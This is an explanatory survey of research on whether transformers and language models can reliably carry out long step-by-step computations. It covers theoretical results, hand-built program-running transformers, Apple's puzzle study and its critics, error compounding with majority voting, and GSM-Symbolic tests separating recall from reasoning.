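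For a deep model, though, the bound doesn't explain any failure on texts that people actually use. With 80 layers, (ln n)⁷⁹/n stays above 1 until n reaches about 10²¹². Qiao and colleagues also leave open whether a transformer with unlimited precision could run every Turing machine without such a margin. They show that training would have probability zero of producing such a transformer if the weights come from a continuous distribution and there are few acceptable ways to write out each solution. This result also concerns perfect performance at every length.

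They then show that external memory removes the limit. In each pass of their agent's loop, one transformer decides whether to continue and another carries out one step, though a single transformer with two prompts can do both. Simple code then writes the result to a memory outside the model, and the loop starts again. For any Turing machine, there is an agent of this kind that simulates it. The precision of the agent's transformers depends on the machine's number of states, but not on the length of the input.

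This is less surprising than it sounds, because the transformers only need to store the machine's finite table of rules, while the memory holds the unlimited tape. Anything that could reliably look up an entry in a table could replace them. The agent as a whole can compute whatever a Turing machine can, but this result doesn't apply to the language model alone.

Qiao and colleagues tested the idea on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with between 1 and 30 operations. A model working alone could write out its reasoning in one response. In the agent version, one call to the model chose the next operation, a second call computed it, and code put the result back into the expression. The agent version raised the accuracy of GLM4.5-air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, from 73% to 83%. With 30 operations, three models gained between 18 and 35 percentage points. On short expressions, the agent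 sometimes did no better or did worse, because each call was another chance to make a mistake.

### Programs built into weights

Engineers have also built transformers that run programs, with weights that are calculated instead of trained. In *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*, Giannou and colleagues (2023) described one whose input holds both the program and its data. The transformer runs in a loop and carries out one instruction on each pass. The only instruction it needs is to subtract one number from another and jump to a different part of the program if the result is zero or less. With enough memory, it can run any program this way. In *Loom*, Turkcan (2026) counts ten layers in this design: one to fetch the instruction, two to read the numbers, three to subtract, one to store the result and three to decide where to go next.

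Loom carries out 22 kinds of instruction in eight layers. It needs only one layer for arithmetic, because an earlier layer rearranges the inputs so that subtraction gives the right result for every instruction. To add 5, for example, it subtracts −5. The standard version has 4.7 million weights, 99.9% of which are zero, and holds programs of up to 928 instructions. Turkcan used Loom to run a sorting program, a Sudoku solver and two games, all written in C. Loom passed all 111 of his tests, and he checked the subtraction layer on all 65,536 pairs of 8-bit numbers.

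Loom takes about 10 milliseconds to run each instruction on a good graphics card, so one move in the game Snake, which needs about 84 instructions, takes nearly a second. Unlike a language model, Loom overwrites a memory of fixed size instead of adding tokens to a text.

In March 2026, the company Percepta announced a transformer that writes out its steps as tokens. *Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026) explains that the model's weights contain an interpreter for WebAssembly, a simple set of instructions that programmers can translate C code into. To compute 3 + 5, the model receives a program that stores 3, stores 5, adds them and outputs the result. It then writes a record of each step, including the values 3, 5 and 8. The model has only seven layers and uses at most five tokens per instruction.

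The model looks up memory with a piece of geometry. An attention head in this model compares pairs of numbers. When the program stores a value at address j, the model labels it with the pair (2j, −j²), and to read address i it uses the pair (i, 1). The score for each stored value is then

2ij − j² = i² − (i − j)²,

which is highest when j equals i. If the model wants address 3, for example, addresses 1 to 5 score 5, 8, 9, 8 and 5. If the program has stored several values at the same address, they all get the same score, so the lookup must also favour the latest one.

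A standard transformer compares the request with every earlier token, which gets slower as the text grows. Because each label is a point on a plane, the software can instead track the outermost points and search only among those. Search time then grows with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so a million tokens take roughly 20 comparisons instead of a million. The shortcut requires hard attention, since softmax would mix in values from other addresses.

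Tzamos reports runs of millions of steps without an error. One program, a Sudoku solver, solved a famously hard puzzle in under three minutes. The reported speed, more than 30,000 tokens a second on an ordinary processor, is fast for a language model, but at five tokens per instruction it comes to about 6,000 instructions a second. An ordinary processor carries out billions a second when it runs a program directly.

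Outside checks have been limited. Percepta has published its code for turning programs into weights. *Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?*, on austegard.com, reports that an independent developer's rebuild of the idea produced records matching those of an ordinary interpreter. Another programmer's partial version, *MLX Python port of Percepta's transformer-vm*, includes tests against Percepta's code, but it doesn't yet have the weights or the transformer, so it can't be used to confirm the speed.

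Engineers have since put such machinery into working language models. *LM2* (Chawla and Dhiman, 2026) describes QwenPU, which adds a simulated processor to the Qwen3.5-4B chatbot as extra layers. The processor can run a tiny story-writing model, but it takes about 25,000 of the chatbot's tokens to produce one character. Chawla and Dhiman build their own story-writing model directly into the layers of a smaller chatbot. This takes only one token per character, though their model predicts text less well. While the smaller chatbot writes a story, only the added layers contribute to the output.

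These constructions prove that a transformer with the right weights can carry out long, exact computations. But engineers chose every weight in the parts that run the programs, so the constructions don't show that training on text would produce anything similar, or that an ordinary chatbot works this way.

### An argument from the cost of one pass

Varin Sikka and Vishal Sikka argue in *Hallucination Stations* (2025) that language models can't carry out tasks above a certain level of complexity:

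1. A model that reads N tokens, with internal lists of d numbers, does about N²d operations in a pass.
2. Some tasks take more operations than that, however clever the method.
3. A model that is given such a task therefore can't do it correctly and will produce a wrong answer.
4. Checking a solution can also take more than N²d operations, so the model can't always check another model's work either.

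This is correct for a single pass, and for short answers without a chain of thought. If the model always got the right answer, its pass would be a method that needs only about N²d operations. But the more important limit on a single pass is the number of steps in sequence, which counting operations leaves out. By Sikka and Sikka's count, the five-cups problem would be easy, since tracking a million shuffles takes only a million table lookups and a pass over a million tokens does more than a trillion operations.

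The argument fails when the model can write before it answers, because the total computation grows with every token. After writing T tokens, the model has done roughly (N + T)²d operations. If a prompt has 1,000 tokens and the chain of thought has 99,000, the model does roughly 10,000 times as many operations as for the prompt alone.

One of Sikka and Sikka's examples is listing all nᵏ strings of k tokens chosen from n, which soon takes more than N²d operations as k grows. With ten letters, there are a million strings of length six. But to list them, a model has to write at least a million tokens, and it gets a new pass for each token. Another example is checking that a proposed route through a set of cities is the shortest possible. For 20 cities, there are about 6 × 10¹⁶ round trips. No known method is fast for every large set of cities, so this is a problem for ordinary computers too.

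Checking an answer often takes much less computation than finding one. A solver may need millions of steps to complete a Sudoku, but checking the finished grid only requires looking at its 27 rows, columns and boxes and comparing the given digits with the original puzzle. A model can also write out the steps of its check.

Sikka and Sikka doubted that reasoning models escape the limit, for two reasons. The first is that each pass still does the same amount of computation, so a single step of the reasoning might be too complex for one pass. Some ways of writing out a solution do include such steps, but the Turing-machine simulation shows that a model can divide any computation into steps that each take only a few lookups.

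Their second reason, that models can't write enough tokens for many complex tasks, is much better. Every model has a context window, which limits how much text it can use. Kolaitis and Sengupta give the example of a 256,000-token window. At Percepta's rate of five tokens per instruction, that would allow about 51,000 instructions. The hard Sudoku could have taken around five million tokens. A window of that size also holds only about half a megabyte of information, assuming a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

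The simulation uses this space poorly because it keeps every step. A program that used three squares of tape for a billion steps would still fill a billion tokens. A model can avoid this by copying the current contents of the tape forward and dropping the older text. Qian Li and Yuyi Wang proved in 2025 that a transformer of fixed size can then run any Turing machine whose tape fits in the window, although it has to write many more tokens. If the data doesn't fit in the window, the system must store some of it outside the model, as Qiao and colleagues' agent does. An ordinary computer can also run out of memory, but even a cheap laptop has thousands of times more space than the window.

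## Tests of carrying out a known procedure

Loom and Percepta's transformer can run long programs without error because engineers calculated their weights for that purpose. To test how well models trained on text do this, researchers choose a procedure that a model probably knows, or write one into the prompt, and check how far the model gets before its first mistake. A model's execution length is the number of steps it can complete before its chance of an error-free run falls below a chosen level. These tests provide evidence about the particular models tested, not about transformers or programs in general.

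### Apple's four puzzles

The best-known test of this kind comes from Apple. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave language models four puzzles whose size they could adjust:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, n disks of different sizes are stacked on one of three pegs. The solver has to rebuild the stack on the third peg, moving one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
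- In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers swap ends of a line that has one empty square. A checker can slide forward or jump over one checker of the other colour. This takes at least (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross a river in a boat for two or three people. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of lettered blocks and can move only the top block of a stack.

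Shojaee and colleagues compared two reasoning models, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, with versions of the same models that don't write long chains of thought. They also measured the accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model had 25 tries at each puzzle size and could write up to 64,000 tokens per try, including its chain of thought. A program checked every move and marked the whole answer wrong if any move was illegal.

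On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary versions did at least as well as the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did clearly better on medium-sized puzzles, but on large ones both kinds scored close to zero. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning nearly always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, and began to fail at eight disks, which take 255. It failed at River Crossing with only three pairs, which takes 11 crossings. Zero successes in 25 tries doesn't prove that a model can't solve a puzzle, since a model that succeeds 10% of the time would score zero in about 7% of such tests. But the same pattern appeared in every reasoning model.

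The chains of thought got longer as the puzzles grew, up to about the size at which accuracy collapsed. Beyond that they got shorter, especially for o3-mini, although the models were mostly well below their token limit. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that this is a fundamental limit on how reasoning models scale.

Shojaee and colleagues also added a solution method to the prompt for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping. Accuracy hardly improved, and the models failed at about the same puzzle sizes as before. They found this surprising because following a method should take much less work than finding one. The result is less surprising for the Tower of Hanoi, whose solution is a standard programming exercise that the models had probably seen many times.

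Shojaee and colleagues used Checker Jumping to answer this objection. However, the method they supplied is a search that tries possible moves one after another and backs out of dead ends. It doesn't determine the next move, so a model that followed it would still have to find the solution itself. The Checker Jumping result is therefore weak evidence that models can't follow instructions.

### The critics' objections

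*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) argued that the collapse resulted mostly from how Apple designed the test. Another version of this reply, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), credits Anthropic's model Claude Opus with most of the writing. Shojaee and colleagues responded to their critics in the version of their paper they published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS.

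Lawsen's first objection was that some solutions were too long for the models to write out. With 15 disks, the shortest solution has 32,767 moves, so the limit of 64,000 tokens allows fewer than two tokens per move. Each move consists of three numbers, so no model could have written out the solution. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed all results for more than 12 disks. Even 12 disks may be too many, because they told the models to include the complete list of moves in their thinking as well as in the answer. Writing 4,095 moves twice leaves fewer than eight tokens each time a move is written.

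But the output limit can't explain failures at eight disks, where a model could spend about 125 tokens on each move even if it wrote the list twice. Shojaee and colleagues also report that the first wrong move usually came early, at around move 40 of 255 with eight disks and within the first 100 or so of 1,023 with ten. One version of Lawsen's comment claims that the Tower of Hanoi runs "systematically exceed" the output limits at the points where models failed, while the other claims only that they "risk" doing so. Only the weaker claim is defensible, and it applies only to the largest puzzles.

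The objection about River Crossing was correct. A three-person boat cannot take six or more pairs across under the rules, so Apple had marked models wrong for not solving impossible puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues now use fewer than six pairs. They call the change a refinement, but they accept that six pairs need a four-person boat. They also point out that accuracy had mostly collapsed at three pairs, where the puzzle is solvable.

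Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated both experiments in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). They asked for the Tower of Hanoi moves in small batches, which removed the problem of long answers, but the models still went wrong at around eight disks. When they left out the impossible River Crossing cases, the models solved puzzles with more than 100 pairs.

This is less impressive than it sounds, and it doesn't conflict with Apple's result for three pairs. Puzzles that large need a boat for at least four people, and with four seats the solver can use an easy pattern in which two pairs cross and one pair rows back. Repeating those two trips gets a hundred pairs across in 197 crossings. Three pairs in a boat for two need only 11 crossings, but the pattern doesn't work with two seats, so the solver has to search for a sequence that does. As *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking*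 points out, the length of a solution is a poor measure of how hard it is to find. River Crossing mostly tests planning, so it isn't good evidence about carrying out a known procedure.

Lawsen also noticed that models sometimes stopped before finishing a solution they may well have been able to complete. According to 9to5Mac (2025), an Apple news site, he quoted outputs that ended with the words "The pattern continues, but I'll stop here to save tokens." Such an output doesn't follow the prompt, but it doesn't show that the model couldn't produce the remaining moves. Stopping early could also explain part of the drop in effort on large puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues don't answer this objection. But stopping to save tokens can't explain all the failures, because it doesn't account for an illegal move at step 40, and an 11-move solution is too short to need cutting off.

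Finally, Lawsen asked models to write a program that prints the moves, rather than list every move, and reports high accuracy in preliminary experiments. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, similarly accept that the collapse happened but attribute it to the experimental conditions. They call it an "agentic gap", meaning a model that can only write text can do less than one that can also use tools.

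Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are probably in the models' training data, so writing one shows little about reasoning. They compare allowing a program to letting a student use software in an exam on integration. The reply is fair if the question is whether the model itself can carry out the steps, because the computer running the program carries them out instead. They also ask how a model that can't reliably take steps in sequence could be expected to write complex code. But a program for the Tower of Hanoi is only about ten lines long, however many moves it prints, so a model can easily be good at writing the program and bad at listing the moves.

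The result for the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks still stands. The models had enough room to write the answer and had very probably learned the method, but they made mistakes carrying it out.

### Arithmetic with every step supplied

Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, designed a test that needs no planning at all. Each prompt contains two numbers and a list of steps, and each step combines two earlier results. A short procedure might start with S₁ = 6 and S₂ = 3 and continue:

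1. S₃ = S₁ + S₂ = 9
2. S₄ = S₃ − S₂ = 6
3. S₅ = S₄ ÷ S₂ = 2
4. S₆ = S₅ × S₃ = 18
5. S₇ = S₆ − S₄ = 12

Panda and colleagues generated 55,000 procedures of 5 to 95 steps and tested 15 models on them. Each model received the steps without the results and had to return the last value. On average, the first answer was correct for 63% of the 5-step procedures and 20% of the 95-step ones.

They also varied how far back a step's inputs could come from. Accuracy fell by a further 23.85 percentage points, on average, when steps could use results from up to seven steps earlier instead of the most recent one. So the models had trouble with finding the right earlier value as well as with the number of steps.

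Many of the failures were outputs with no readable answer rather than wrong sums. The share of outputs with a readable answer fell by about 25 percentage points between the shortest and the longest procedures, which could account for more than half of the drop in accuracy. Models also wrote out fewer steps than the procedure contained, and did so more often as procedures got longer. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b often gave its answer near the start of the output without writing out the steps, so it went without the extra serial computation that a chain of thought provides. Once a model had given a wrong answer, it almost never gave the right one later in the same output.

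The test also measures how well models multiply long numbers. Accuracy was about 35 points higher on procedures with only addition or only subtraction than on those with only multiplication or only division. Repeated multiplication produced results above 10¹⁹⁰, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference value to three decimal places. A model could therefore perform every step in the right order and still be marked wrong because of one incorrect digit.

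The averages support only limited conclusions, because 12 of the 15 models have 30 billion parameters or fewer and none is a commercial frontier model. But Kimi K2.5, an open model with about a trillion parameters, and gpt-oss-120b each lost more than 55 points between 5 and 95 steps, so size alone didn't prevent the decline. Panda and colleagues ran each model only once per procedure and always took the highest-scoring token. DeepSeek-R1 did worse in Apple's test when tokens were chosen that way, so other settings might have given somewhat better results.

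### Keeping a running total

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) used easier arithmetic in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. Their prompt contains a dictionary that gives a whole number from −99 to 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. The model then receives words from the dictionary and must keep a running total of their values. If "apple" is 12 and "chair" is −30, the total goes from 0 to 12 and then to −18. Each step takes one lookup and one addition, and the words supplied determine which values to add, so the model doesn't have to plan.

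In the first experiment, models received one word at a time and had to answer without a chain of thought. All but the smallest were almost always right about the first total, but the larger ones kept the total right for many more words than the smaller ones. Even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting all of the first 15 totals right.

The models also became less accurate as they went on. This could be because the text was getting longer or because it contained the model's own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues separated the two explanations by editing the model's earlier answers. With only correct totals in the history, models of more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect at the hundredth word. The more wrong totals the history contained, the more mistakes the same models made. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest that it comes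 from training a model to continue a text in the most likely way, since a text full of wrong sums is likely to continue with more of them.

Reasoning models from the Qwen3 family didn't have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have made them less likely to continue a pattern. They also worked out each turn without referring to their earlier answers. Removing the earlier turns from the text helped ordinary models too.

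Sinha and colleagues then gave models all the words at once and looked for the longest list each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without a chain of thought, even very large models managed no more than six words. With a chain of thought, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, xAI's Grok 4 reached 384, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 2,176. These models are from 2025, and the companies' later models may well handle longer lists.

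The order of the words doesn't affect the sum, so a model could add their values in groups. A list of 2,176 words is therefore a less demanding test of serial computation than 2,176 shuffles of five cups, because the order of the shuffles matters. Sinha and colleagues recommend more sequential tasks for future tests.

### How small errors compound

If a model gets each step right with probability p, and its errors are independent, its chance of completing n steps without a mistake is pⁿ. The computer scientist Yann LeCun used this calculation in a 2023 talk, on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed" ("autoregressive" means writing one token at a time). He argued that any constant error rate makes a correct answer exponentially less likely as the answer gets longer.

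For the Tower of Hanoi, the formula gives:

| Disks | Moves | Success with 1 error in 100 moves | Success with 1 error in 1,000 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% | 94% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | Almost 0 | 2% |

Each extra disk in the Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles the number of moves, so a constant error rate per move makes accuracy drop steeply between five and eight disks. A graph of accuracy against the number of disks would show a collapse, even though the model's error rate per move had not changed. This is a simpler explanation for the collapse than a fundamental limit on reasoning.

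Shojaee and colleagues tried to rule out a related explanation, that the collapse comes from the random choice of tokens over a long answer. They ran DeepSeek-R1 so that it always picked the highest-scoring token, and it still collapsed. It solved none of the eight-disk puzzles, compared with 18.2% with random choice. This is good evidence against randomness as the cause, but not against compounding errors. If the highest-scoring token is wrong at one move in a hundred, a model that always picks it will make mistakes at that rate.

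Still, a constant error rate doesn't fit the results very well. With ten disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made more than 100 correct moves, but with 12 disks it failed before move 50, even though the method is the same. With a 1% error rate, it would solve the five-disk puzzle only 73% of the time, but it was nearly perfect there. In the experiments with running totals, the error rate of ordinary models rose as the task went on, so their chance of success fell faster than pⁿ.

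By contrast, the average success rate that Panda and colleagues report falls more slowly than the formula predicts. A 63% success rate over 5 steps implies that p is about 0.912, which predicts a success rate of 0.015% over 95 steps. They measured 20%, probably because the average combines reliable models and easy operations, for which long procedures still succeed, with unreliable models and hard operations, for which even short ones fail.

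LeCun's formula also gives grounds for optimism. If we solve pⁿ = s for n, the number of steps at which the chance of success falls to s is

n = ln s / ln p.

For a 50% chance of success, the execution length is 69 steps with one error in 100, 693 with one in 1,000 and 6,931 with one in 10,000. Sinha and colleagues conclude that small improvements on short tasks can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can finish. Raising single-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% is a gain of only 0.9 percentage points, but it multiplies the execution length by about ten. By the same formula, GPT-5's 80% success rate on 2,176 words implies about one error in 9,750 steps, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's 80% success rate on 120 words implies about one in 540.

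This doesn't refute LeCun, since any constant error rate still leads to failure on a long enough task. The weak point of his argument is the assumption that mistakes are never corrected. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, point out that ordinary computers lose and flip bits all the time but are reliable because they correct these errors as they go. A model could likewise check its work, or a program could compare several answers to the same step.

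### A million moves without an error

The Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. A model that averages one error per 1,000 moves has a chance of about 10⁻⁴⁵⁶ of making them all without an error in one try.

Suppose that a program instead asks the model for each move three times and takes the majority answer. If e is the error rate and the three answers are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong is

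3e²(1 − e) + e³ ≈ 3e²,

or about 3 in a million for e = 0.001. Over the whole puzzle, that makes about 3.1 wrong moves on average, and the chance of having none is about 4%. With five answers, a wrong majority needs at least three errors. The chance of this is about 10e³, or one in 100 million, and the system then completes the puzzle about 99% of the time. So two more votes per move turn almost certain failure into almost certain success. This assumes the worst about the errors, namely that all the wrong answers agree with one another.

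Meyerson and colleagues used a more efficient rule. Their program keeps asking until one answer has k more votes than any other. If only one wrong answer competes with the right one, the right one wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

With a required lead of three votes (k = 3) and one error in 1,000, the chance of completing all 20 disks is about 99.9%. The first three answers nearly always agree, so this method averages barely more than three votes per move. It uses fewer votes than a majority of five and is less likely to fail. The required lead grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps.

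They ran the full puzzle with GPT-4.1 mini, a small non-reasoning model from OpenAI, and k = 3. The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly, using more than three million calls to the model.

Voting on single moves keeps the cost down. Meyerson and colleagues calculate what the voting would cost if each call produced several moves and all of them had to match. With one error per 1,000 moves, chunks of 1,000 moves would cost about 2.7 times as much in total, and chunks of 10,000 about 22,000 times as much, because so few chunks would be free of errors. This may help explain why Sinha and colleagues gained little from majority voting on the answers to whole tasks.

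Voting depends on the errors being reasonably independent. In a trial on 10,000 positions, GPT-4.1 mini never got the same position wrong in two separate runs. In the full puzzle, however, the first two votes were both wrong more often than they would have been if errors were independent. Meyerson and colleagues reduced the problem by discarding badly formatted answers and those longer than 750 tokens, since answers of more than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time.

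One position, at step 10,241, needed 18 votes. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and in some answers the model mistook the first disk in a list for the top one. It so put disk 13 on disk 14, which was at the bottom of a pile of 11 disks. If the model had made this mistake more than half the time, more votes would have made the wrong move more likely to win.

The designers supplied most of the procedure. Each call to the model contained the positions of all the disks, the previous move and this rule:

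- If the previous move did not move disk 1, move disk 1 one peg clockwise.
- If it did, make the only legal move that doesn't involve disk 1.

In each call, the model applied the rule once and wrote out the new positions. Ordinary code stored the positions, passed them to the next call, counted the votes, checked that no disk had gone missing and stopped after the last move. The agent of Qiao and colleagues worked in much the same way. The result therefore shows what a system built around a language model can do, but it doesn't show that GPT-4.1 mini could write a million correct moves, or even a thousand, on its own.

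Meyerson and colleagues say they were testing whether models could carry out a given strategy, not whether they could find one, though they add that models most often suggest this same strategy when not given one. Solving the puzzle was not the aim, since a short program can do that without a language model.

In a more general version, the model itself splits a problem into two simpler ones, voting on how to split it, how to solve the parts and how to combine the results. With enough votes, this version multiplied pairs of five-digit numbers without an error and was right about 95% of the time on six-digit ones. The designers supplied the scheme of splitting and voting, but the model chose the parts. Many real tasks will be harder to split, because nobody knows the steps in advance or checking whether two answers agree takes judgement.

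### Doing it without paper

Shojaee and colleagues didn't test people on their puzzles. Few people could correctly dictate 255 moves of the Tower of Hanoi without pegs or paper, but one wrong move wouldn't show that they didn't understand the puzzle. Similarly, a model's mistake at move 40 doesn't show that it lacks a general method, and getting the first 39 moves right is some evidence that it has one.

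The comparison is fairest for a model that has to answer without a chain of thought, as in the test where very large models could add up no more than six numbers. Many people would also lose track after adding a few two-digit numbers in their heads. A reasoning model can write down the positions of the disks after every move and use them for the next one, much as a person would on paper. A careful person who did this could probably continue for hundreds of moves, and would have a good chance of noticing an illegal one. The failures of reasoning models at eight disks are therefore a real weakness, but one of reliability. GPT-4.1 mini, a weaker model, succeeded when it had the positions and the rule in front of it at every step, which supports this reading.

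Some of the successes are better evidence of computation than others. The shortest solution to the Tower of Hanoi with five disks is always the same 31 moves, so a model could have memorised it. But Sinha and colleagues generated random word lists whose totals nobody had ever written down, and there are far too many possible lists of 2,176 words to store, so GPT-5 must have worked out the totals it got right.

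## Tests that change the question to separate recall from reasoning

Most questions in popular tests are on the internet with their answers, so a model may have seen them in training. To find out whether a model is recalling an answer, researchers rewrite the question so that it needs the same steps but has a different answer. A model that works out its answers should do about as well on the new version, while one that recalls them should do worse.

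### One problem in three versions

GSM8K, a well-known collection of school maths problems, includes one about a child's toys. There are 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings, and a new tube of bouncy balls brings the total to 62. The first three numbers add up to 48, so the tube contains 62 − 48 = 14 balls.

A researcher could change the names and use 64 blocks, 37 animals, 52 rings and a total of 271. The steps are the same, but the first three numbers now add up to 153 and the answer is 118, so a model that has memorised "14" gets it wrong.

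The researcher then adds the sentence "Six of the stacking rings are slightly smaller than the others." The answer is still 118. A model that tends to turn every number into an operation might subtract 6 from the number of rings and answer 124.

Changing the numbers in a problem stops a model from recalling the answer, but it could still recall the method, such as adding the parts and subtracting the sum from the total. A model that applies a remembered method to new numbers is still working out the answer, as a student does when using long division.

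### GSM-Symbolic

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each. The team, mostly at Apple, tested 25 models, which saw eight worked examples and wrote out their steps. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Irrelevant statement added |
|---|---|---|---|
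| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 22.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| Llama 3 8B (instruct) | 74.0 | 74.6 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

Changing only the names made little difference on average, while changing the numbers lowered most scores. Making the problems longer lowered scores further. With two extra conditions per problem, Phi-3.5-mini fell to 44.8% and GPT-4o to 88.0%, though o1-preview still scored 94.0%. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that language models can't reason logically and instead imitate solution steps from their training data.

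Even in 2024, the new numbers gave little support to this claim about the strongest models. GPT-4o lost only a tenth of a percentage point. The case against the smaller models is stronger, but it holds only if the new questions were no harder than the old ones and the drops were too large to be due to chance.

### Harder numbers and luck

In the toy problem, the new questions were harder. The template allows totals from 100 to 500 and between 85 and 200 bouncy balls, so it can't produce the original problem, which has 62 toys and 14 balls. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* uses the models' accuracy at plain addition to estimate how much the larger numbers matter. Phi-3.5-mini would get all the arithmetic right 86.6% of the time with numbers close to the originals, and 82.1% with the template's numbers. That 4.5-point difference is most of the 5.9 points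 the model lost on the whole test, although it comes from a single template. For Llama 3 8B, the estimated difference is only 0.8 points.

Luck matters because there were only 100 original problems. A model that solves 88 of them could have a true success rate from about 80% to 93%, so a score of 82.1% on the new versions needn't mean that anything changed. In an ICLR Blogposts analysis that tested each model separately, only three of the 25 did significantly worse on the new questions, and one did significantly better. Two of those four results are doubtful. Mirzadeh and colleagues list the same score on the new questions for the basic and chat-tuned versions of Gemma 7B, and likewise for Llama 3 8B, which looks like a copying error. Taken together, the models declined slightly, but the evidence for this was weak.

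Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the test on 20 of the open models, using a statistical method that allows for some problems being harder than others. Eight models did significantly worse on the new versions. The new problems also contained larger numbers overall, and when the researchers corrected for this, the drop was no longer significant in four of the eight, though that doesn't prove it was zero. For Microsoft's small Phi-2, the drop also disappeared when the model wrote a Python function and a computer did the arithmetic. Phi-2 seems to have chosen the right calculations but made mistakes carrying them out.

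Arithmetic errors don't explain every drop in accuracy. Mirzadeh and colleagues checked the equations that Gemma 2 9B wrote in its answers and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new questions. If an answer contains four equations, that difference would lower accuracy by a little over 2 points, but the model's accuracy fell by about 8. The only explanation Długosz and colleagues found for the drop in this model and in Mathstral, a model trained for mathematics, was that the models had memorised patterns in training. In both, the drop was significant only with the original prompt format, which would make sense if familiar wording triggers recall.

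Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under their critics' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. They argue that someone who understands a problem should solve every version of it, so any variation in a model's accuracy between versions counts against the model. This is reasonable when only the names change, since a new name doesn't make a problem harder, but less reasonable when the numbers change, because people who understand a problem still sometimes forget a carry or miscopy a number.

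### The kiwis that were too small

Every model did significantly worse when a problem included an irrelevant statement, and the drop was far more than larger numbers or luck could explain. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, but o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. In another, o1-preview had to add up a shopping bill at today's prices. The problem included the fact that prices were 10% lower last year, and the model took 10% off.

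Children make similar mistakes. In a French experiment from around 1980, researchers told primary-school pupils that a ship was carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked how old the captain was. Most of the pupils combined the numbers to get an age. Teachers and the people who write the examples that models learn from usually put only useful numbers in a problem.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the models were making a sensible guess about what the question meant. Apple had not released these problems, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 new statements that were meant to be irrelevant. On the full set, Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the 2024 version of GPT-4o showed a drop like the original one. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then kept only the 117 statements it judged truly irrelevant. On those, the models lost between 0 and 2 points, which is statistically indistinguishable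 from no loss.

The old GPT-4o did just as well on the filtered questions, so the change came from the filter and doesn't show that models have improved since 2024. The filter is questionable because a statement that misleads one language model is likely to look relevant to another, so GPT-5.5 may have removed the statements that make the test difficult. One statement it rejected gave last month's price for an item, which shouldn't confuse a careful reader. When Opus 4.6 did the filtering instead, its choices often differed from GPT-5.5's, but the drop was still indistinguishable from zero. Testing people on both sets of questions would be a better way to find the ambiguous ones. The kiwi answers still look like real mistakes, because small kiwis should be counted too.

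### Familiar tasks under unfamiliar rules

Researchers can also keep the task and change its rules. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues, 2023) does this with 11 tasks, including arithmetic in unusual number bases. Base 9 has no digit 9, so a column carries when it reaches nine instead of ten. To add 35 and 48 in base 9, you first add 5 and 8 to get thirteen, which is one nine plus four, so you write 4 and carry 1. The next column is 3 + 4 + 1 = 8, so the answer is 84. A model that adds in base 10 instead will answer 83.

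GPT-4 almost always added correctly in base 10 but was much less accurate in base 9, though it still got some answers right. Other tasks showed the same pattern. This is good evidence that GPT-4's skill at addition depended on practice with base 10. It isn't good evidence that GPT-4 recalled its answers, because most adults know how to add and would also be slower and less accurate in base 9.

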